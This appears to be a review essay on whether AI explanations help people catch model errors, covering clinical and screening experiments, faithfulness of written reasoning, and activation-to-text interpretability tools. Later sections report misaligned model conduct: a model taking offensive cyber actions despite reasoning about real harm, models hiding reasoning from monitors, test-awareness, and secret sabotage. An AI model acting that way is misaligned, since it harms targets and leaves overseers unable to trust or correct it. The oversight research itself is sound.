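In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and left the model's mistakes in the advice.

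| Advice from the model | Accuracy of the model | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and justified | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

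The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. But the last column shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

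Better advice may explain much of the gain. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 patients right instead of 15, which could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to five percentage points. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant benefit among patients for whom all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, but the researchers note that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom the advice made the most difference. The model was wrong about only four patients when it reasoned step by step, so the experiment can't settle how reasoning affects radiologists' ability to catch errors.

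The ranked list did worst, although doctors are used to weighing several diagnoses and the list might have encouraged them to doubt the first one. It included the right diagnosis lower down for three of the seven patients whose top diagnosis was wrong. However, the three formats failed on partly different patients, and some wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting than others.

A larger experiment on screening proposals found that written reasons could cancel out the benefit of a language model's advice. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, describes how 228 evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. Some worked alone, some saw the model's verdict of "pass" or "reject", and some saw the verdict with written reasons. Four human experts supplied the benchmark. The verdict alone brought evaluators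 closer to the experts, but the verdict with reasons did not. The reasons were most persuasive when the model recommended rejection, and evaluators who saw them rejected substantially more proposals that the experts wanted to keep.

This summary is probably based on a field experiment first described in a working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024). The experiment involved 72 experts and 156 community screeners, 228 people in total. A conference version with the same title (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's reasons influenced subjective judgments at every level of expertise.

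Evaluators agreed with about 75% of the model's verdicts whether or not they saw reasons, compared with 54% for people working alone. The reasons mainly changed which verdicts people overrode. The experts' opinion is a weaker standard than a confirmed diagnosis, because nobody can know which rejected ideas would have succeeded. For the same reason, evaluators could not check the model's arguments. Classifier explanations also tended to mislead people under these conditions.

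### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of whether a written explanation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this quality *error verifiability*. Readers judge answers with and without the explanation, and their judgments without it divide the answers into four groups. Here is an invented example:

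| The model's answer | Judgment without the explanation | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 60% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 85% |
| Right | Rejected | 70% |
| Right | Accepted | 95% |

The score is the plain average of the last column, here 0.775. Someone who accepts every answer gets 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, for a score of 0.5, however accurate the model is. Unlike average accuracy, the measure doesn't reward people for simply agreeing. The score also rises when an explanation corrects a reader's mistaken first impression, and falls when it leads the reader to abandon a correct one.

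Zhu and colleagues tested explanations on 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign that seeing the working helped. Presumably the students could solve many of the problems themselves.

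Three language models replaced the students for the rest of the study, so the remaining results are predictions about people. The models' judgments agreed moderately well with the students', at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One result is that more accurate models don't produce more useful explanations. Training raised one small model's accuracy on school arithmetic by 56 points, but error verifiability hardly changed. A later training stage, which teaches a model to write answers that people prefer, made errors harder to catch. When raters had accepted a wrong answer shown without an explanation, adding the explanation led them to reject it 72% of the time before this stage and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong answers sound as fluent as right ones.

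Among seven models of different sizes, the most accurate tended to score lowest, and the gap came mainly from wrong answers. This may be partly because more accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, where errors are difficult to see. The measure accounts for difficulty only roughly, by whether a rater misjudged the answer without help.

Two methods raised the scores, and both added information that the original explanation lacked. For mathematics, the software compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it used the results of outside fact-checking. Rewriting the explanations in another style didn't help, and neither did wording them to match the model's confidence. These results support Fok and Weld's argument that people need something to check an answer against.

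Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) also used language models as readers in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They had language models describe, in up to six bullet points, the SHAP scores of a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models then performed five tasks with different combinations of data, scores and descriptions. The descriptions had received high ratings for clarity and plausibility in earlier work, but they didn't improve accuracy on any task.

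In the first task, the judges had to say whether a prediction's error was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose. But 29 of the 60 errors were medium, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time. Because the judges did worse than that in both conditions, the task is a weak test of whether an explanation can help.

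The other findings are more worrying. The prose increased the judges' confidence, and a control with placebo text indicated that the mere presence of text caused the increase. When the researchers fed the prediction model abnormal data, judges who saw the prose were less likely to flag the model's predictions as unreliable, apparently because the prose made the strange inputs sound reasonable. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the prose. In experiments with people, SHAP charts increased confidence in a similar way, but it is still an inference that prose would hide abnormal data from a human reader.

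### Is written reasoning faithful?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer can read this text for signs of trouble, as OpenAI's monitoring system does automatically. This works only if the model writes down the considerations that affect its actions.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes helps the people overseeing it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during exercises. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm in its reasoning but still took offensive actions. A person or monitor reading that reasoning would have had grounds to intervene.

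Such warnings may be rarer in recent models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their work without writing it down, an accurate transcript can still omit what an overseer needs. Neither finding shows that the models write false reasons.

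Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers seldom know a model's real reasons, so they have little to compare its written reasoning with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a method for testing whether existing measures of faithful reasoning are reliable. The thesis compares written reasoning with short written explanations and highlighted words, and concludes that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for every task.

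The thesis also describes highlights that make checking easier by showing how parts of the text are connected. In a fact-checking example, ordinary highlights might mark the name "Rodney" as important, while these link "Rodney" in the claim to the same name in the evidence, so a reader can see which parts to compare. The thesis also looks for ways to base written explanations on such highlights, because a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model can give people unjustified confidence.

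Until researchers can measure faithfulness better, an overseer should stop an agent that writes that it intends to get around a restriction, because stopping it does little harm even if the text turns out to be misleading. If the text looks harmless, the overseer still needs to check the agent's actions.

### Two answers or smaller questions

People might catch more errors if they saw a model's second choice as well as its first, or if they answered only the part of a question that the model was unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions without help, and so did GPT-5-mini.

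The researchers first combined the separate answers by using the model's answer when its confidence was high and the people's answer when it was low. This was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have been right about 78% of the time. The combined method fell far short of that limit because the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

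They then selected 191 questions on which the model was least confident. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But accuracy improved by 17.4 points when the model was right and by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. As in many experiments with attributions, people gained mainly by accepting good advice.

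In the other approach, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it could and passed the uncertain ones to a person. It then combined the results into a final answer. The gains depended on the task:

| Type of question | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | +25 |
| Very hard expert questions | +18 |
| Finding facts by searching | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |

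Each figure comes from at most about 30 questions, so the sizes are rough. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who looks up a missing fact adds information the model didn't have, whereas someone who chooses between two finished answers may just pick the more convincing one.

The deception result matters most for agents. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The police tip could have passed a similar review if a person had confirmed that the form was complete and that the street matched the one on the page, but nobody had asked whether the sender could have seen anything. If the model chooses the questions, it can omit the one that would expose the problem.

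How well people detected deception without help also varied between sets of questions. On one set, the majority verdict was right 83% of the time, about the same as the model. On another, from a benchmark about agents that may be secretly sabotaging their tasks, the majority verdict was right 42% of the time and the model 58%. These people had no special training, so professional overseers might do better.

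### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers are trying to read what a model computes as well as what it writes. At each step, a language model represents its input as *activations*, long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that turns these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together and score each description by how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals.

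The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in the activations to support an accurate reconstruction. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and a description could contain useful information alongside false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. An auditor would want to know this, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and they did better with the tool than without it. Because the auditors were AI systems, the benchmark doesn't show how much the descriptions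 would help a person.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another method, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Their version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

These tools need access to the model's activations, which an outside auditor often can't get. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in couldn't even send questions to the main model involved. Henry also points to a December 2025 assessment in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, all of which are typical of agents.

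By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitors on its working systems. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. It is still unclear whether the translations help human overseers stop harmful actions in time. Researchers could test this by planting such actions in realistic agent runs, giving only some overseers the translations, and counting how many harmful actions each group stops and how many harmless ones it blocks.
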